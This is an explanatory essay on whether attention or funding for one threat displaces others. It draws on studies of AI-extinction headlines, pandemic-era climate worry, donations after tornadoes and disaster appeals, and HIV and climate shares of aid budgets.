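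The death toll per ton is probably the least reliable number. If warming is ten times as deadly as Wagner thinks, the farms prevent 4,000 deaths, still fewer than the bank's health programmes would. Those programmes may also be less effective than the best charities. If they are a fifth as effective, they save 4,000 lives, so it takes both errors to make the two options equal.

The campaigners could fairly reply that the solar farms also produce electricity, which may be worth more than the avoided emissions where clinics and factories have no power. But if electricity is their real reason, they should support the cheapest reliable source, even where that isn't solar.

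The answers change if the same campaigners ask a rich country to build the solar farms at home with $100 million that would otherwise be spent widening a motorway. The farms still prevent only 400 deaths, but no clinic loses its funding, and the campaigners only have to show that 400 lives and the electricity are worth more than a wider road.

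## Whether one cause takes money and attention from others

The objection to campaigning against one threat assumes that the campaign takes money or attention away from something better. Researchers call this displacement and can test for it. How much displacement to expect depends on the resource. A reader can worry more about one threat without worrying less about another. A household can give to an earthquake appeal by spending less on restaurants, without cutting its other donations. But a ministry with a capped budget has to fund new work by cutting another programme, and a parliament that spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another.

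### Reading about extinction

Critics complained in 2023 that talk of extinction from AI distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how much it would matter.

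The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of AI's present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (out of 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (out of 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
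| Impact (out of 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which the critics predicted, narrowly misses significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall, but all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British.

Participants could give every harm the highest rating, whereas an editor or a regulator has to choose among them. A few headlines may also have less effect than a years-long campaign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding and regulation.

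### The pandemic and the pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. Covid-19 gave researchers a chance to test this, because it arrived suddenly and frightened almost everyone. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tracked people's worries and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, their worry about climate change did not fall, but they paid less attention to it.

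*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary results from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose, presumably because lockdowns were closing businesses. A new threat can therefore draw attention to problems that seem connected with it.

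British evidence is similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33 percent thought the reverse.

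On Twitter, however, the share of British posts that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first months. Only 1.5 percent of posts mentioned "covid", too few to have halved the share just by adding to the total. People talked about climate change much less, though they remained about as concerned as before.

School strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British climate target all came between the survey's two rounds, and might have raised concern about climate change by as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who had heard of these events changed their views no more than people who hadn't. They suggest instead that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people. Earlier research had found that concern about it did fall in the recession after 2008, so a less familiar threat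 might still lose attention during a crisis.

The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh read the evidence differently. In a study of Twitter described by the Association of American Universities, they found that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). They took this as support for a finite pool of worry. But the tone of tweets is an indirect measure of worry, and it depends on who is still tweeting about the subject. Surveys that question the same people twice are better evidence. Still, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

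University of Colorado Boulder (2020) reports experiments in which people who briefly focused on an environmental risk found it more frightening and more worth reducing. If losing attention has the opposite effect over several years, a threat that drops out of the news could still lose public support eventually. The British survey was conducted too early in the pandemic to test this.

### Funders and governments after 2023

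Public interest in extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, but this does not seem to have taken money from groups that work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American funder, gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly average from $114,000 to about $443,000. The foundation also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

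These grants show that funding did not collapse, but they can't rule out a smaller loss. Foundations take months to reach a decision, so Ford may have settled on its August grants before the spring's headlines had any effect. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing after the release of ChatGPT, so the groups might have raised even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Alarm about extinction could just as easily have helped them by keeping AI in the news.

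How governments divided their attention among AI risks depended on how much room they had. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023, which could have as many sections as its drafters liked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) The international summit on AI safety that Britain held in November 2023 lasted two days, and three of its four discussions about risk concerned catastrophic or existential threats. The fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already working on those subjects, so giving them less time may not have been a loss.

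A legislature is more like the summit than the order, because its members have a limited number of days for hearings and votes. However, one bill can address several problems, and a popular subject can bring attention to a neglected one. To measure displacement, we would need to know which bill a committee would otherwise have taken up. Counting the bills on present harms doesn't tell us that, because without the competing cause, legislators might have passed more of those bills or might have spent the time on an unrelated subject, such as farm subsidies.

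### Giving after disasters

Economists know more about donations, because tax returns and bank records show what people gave before and after an appeal. Deryugina and Marx (2021), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied giving after 327 deadly tornadoes in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes suit this kind of study because nobody can predict where they will strike. They compared giving in years when a tornado killed people elsewhere in the donor's state with giving in years when none did. They focused on donors more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, since people closer to it may have lost money themselves or helped in ways that tax returns don't record.

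Total giving rose by about $2.2 million for each death, which would not have happened if people had only moved gifts from one charity to another. The true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $4 million. Charities near the donors' homes did not lose money. But tax returns don't show which charities people supported, so Deryugina and Marx could not check whether a donor in Alabama skipped a gift to a malaria charity in New York. They can say only that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

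The study covers households that list their donations to reduce their tax. These are about 30 percent of households, but they give about 84 percent of the money that individuals donate. Poorer families may have less room to increase their giving, but the study can't show whether this is so.

Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, tracked where donors' money went using records from British charity accounts, which work like bank accounts except that the holder can only give the money away. According to a 2017 version of the paper, 107,559 donors used the accounts to support more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In the same period, thirteen large aid charities launched six joint appeals after disasters abroad.

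In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to the disaster charities were almost five times their normal level. Donations to all other charities also rose, by 10 percent, then fell below normal for several weeks. Over twenty weeks this rise and fall cancelled out, because donors had only given earlier what they would have given anyway. Total giving over that period was almost 7 percent higher than usual. Anyone who looked only at the first five weeks would have wrongly concluded that the appeals raised extra money for other charities too.

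Scharf and colleagues calculate that other charities would have lost 4.5 percent of their income if the disaster charities' whole gain had come from them. The measured loss was 0.8 percent, or about 18 pence for each extra pound, and the true loss could easily have been zero. The imaginary campaign in the previous section, which raised money for a threat where each dollar did less good than one spent on malaria, broke even when 40 percent of its money came from malaria programmes. At 18 percent it would do more good than harm. But the British data rule out complete displacement more firmly than they rule out 40 percent displacement, and one kind of charity can lose more than the average. Health charities received 5 percent less over the twenty weeks. That might be chance, since the researchers looked at several categories, but a real loss would matter to anyone comparing disaster relief with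 medical research.

Another doubt is that part of each gift came from savings already set aside for charity, since holders can't take money out of the accounts for their own use. Somebody who empties an account faster has not necessarily given more in the long run. Giving returned to its normal level after the twenty weeks and did not drop below it, which suggests that holders topped up their accounts. However, the records don't show whether they gave less in other ways. Most holders were also unusually generous, with just over half in the top tenth of British donors.

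An earthquake appeal responds to a sudden need and soon ends, unlike a campaign about a threat that may be decades away. So the same researchers looked at two yearly British telethons that raise money for continuing problems such as child poverty. Gifts to other charities rose in the weeks after the broadcasts, and this time they did not fall later. Sarah Smith, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association in *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022) that an appeal may remind people to give in general. That explanation may have limits, because in the 2017 paper only people who gave to the disaster appeals increased their other gifts.

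Other studies have found displacement. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, reports that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while donations to American politicians and parties fell by 18.8 percent. Tax data on charitable gifts wouldn't show this, because political donations don't count as charity. A campaign to change the law may therefore compete with a disaster appeal for donations more than a hospital does. Some of the missing political donations may have arrived after the six weeks, though.

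Many laboratory experiments find that a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. But participants often divide a sum that the researcher gives them, which makes displacement more likely than at home, where money for a new gift can come from anywhere in the household budget. The tornado and telethon results are probably a better guide to fundraising aimed at the public.

### HIV and other health aid

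Governments that give aid usually set a total first and then divide it, so displacement should be easier to find in their aid budgets. HIV is the best-known case. In 2008 the health policy researcher Jeremy Shiffman compared what donors had promised for different health problems since the early 1990s. He found that HIV's share rose from about 5 percent in 1992–3 to about 30 percent in 2003–5, according to a summary by the Center for Global Development. Over the same period, total health aid grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion, adjusted for inflation.

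| | 1992–3 | 2003–5 |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | about $0.1 billion | about $3.3 billion |
| All other health aid | about $2.6 billion | about $7.8 billion |

Aid for other health problems tripled, even though their share of the total fell substantially. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew more slowly than aid for HIV, and only family planning received less than before. HIV seems to have displaced aid for everything else if we compare shares, but almost none of it if we compare dollars. Neither comparison shows how much the other problems would have received without the campaign against HIV, because donors might have spent the extra billions on malaria or might never have given them.

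Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to answer this by comparing countries, using records of aid that donors paid out between 1991 and 2007. Their working paper lists 44 countries that had HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and weak health systems. When a country received more money for HIV, it tended to receive less for its health system in the same year and less for malaria the year after. Aid for tuberculosis did not fall. People with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, so donors may have treated the two diseases as one problem.

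The effect on health systems was small. A 1 percent increase in HIV aid was associated with a fall of about 0.09 percent in aid for health systems. If a country received $10 million for each purpose and its HIV aid doubled, its health system would lose about $600,000. The estimate for malaria is too large to believe, because it implies that a 10 percent rise in HIV aid would cut a country's malaria funding by almost two thirds. It is at most weak evidence that HIV aid reduces malaria funding, since whatever made the estimate so large could also have affected its sign. Lordan and colleagues found no clear displacement in countries where 1 percent of adults or fewer had HIV.

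These findings are compatible with Shiffman's. Aid for malaria can grow worldwide while donors pass over the countries that have just received a large HIV grant. The comparison between countries can't detect changes that affected all of them at once, such as new money brought in by the HIV campaign. It also doesn't show that the shift from malaria to HIV did harm. The Copenhagen panel of 2004 ranked HIV control above malaria control, so by its ranking the shift was an improvement.

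### Climate finance inside aid budgets

In 2009 rich countries promised poor countries $100 billion a year by 2020 to deal with climate change, and said the money would be "new and additional". They never agreed on what it had to be additional to. A government can claim that its climate finance is additional because it exceeds last year's, even if the whole increase comes from its education programmes.

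Britain promised £11.6 billion of climate finance over the five years to March 2026 and paid for it from the aid budget. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027, with 0.37 percent planned for the financial year that began in April 2026. When the total shrinks, keeping a promise to one cause means deeper cuts to the others. Suppose a country spends £10 billion on aid, including £2 billion for the climate, and then cuts the total by 40 percent, as Britain planned to. If it protects the climate money, spending on everything else falls by half, from £8 billion to £4 billion.

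| | Before the cut | Every programme cut equally | Climate programme protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | £2 billion | £1.2 billion | £2 billion |
| Everything else | £8 billion | £4.8 billion | £4 billion |

Protecting the climate programme leaves £800 million less for the others. In this case, funding one cause necessarily takes money from the rest, at least when each project serves only one purpose. But an irrigation system that helps farmers survive droughts belongs in both categories, and moving it from one to the other doesn't reduce the funding for any project.

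Governments sometimes move existing projects from one budget category to another. In 2023 Britain began to count part of its existing humanitarian aid, and part of its payments to development banks, towards its climate target. This raised reported climate finance without taking money from other programmes. Official totals can therefore exaggerate both climate spending and the amount diverted from other aid, so a critic who wants to know what poor countries lost has to look for programmes that closed. Displacement is also harder to measure at development banks, because they lend most of their money, get it back and can borrow more. A loan for a solar farm displaces a loan for a school only if the bank or the borrowing country has reached its limit.

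### Where the money went in 2025

The aid cuts of 2025 show that money taken from one cause may not go to a more cost-effective one. Britain cut its aid budget and said the savings would pay for defence. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes. In July Congress also took back about $8 billion it had already approved for foreign aid, without assigning the money to another cause. Some of the most cost-effective programmes, including the vaccine fund Gavi, lost funding too.

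Private donors could not fill a gap of that size. Official aid was about $212 billion in 2024, so the 9 to 17 percent drop forecast for 2025 would be $19 billion to $36 billion. GiveWell's grants in 2025 totaled $418 million, about 1 to 2 percent of that drop.

Governments made these cuts to spend less on aid, so they aren't evidence of what a ministry would do if it kept its total budget and re-ranked its programmes. Gill and Lomborg want the development banks to do this, and if the budget were protected, the money might well go to nutrition or vaccines. But critics of climate aid can't assume the budget will stay the same size. If a minister responds to their complaint by cancelling a £100 million solar project and returning the money to the treasury, the villages lose their electricity and none of the money goes to vaccines.
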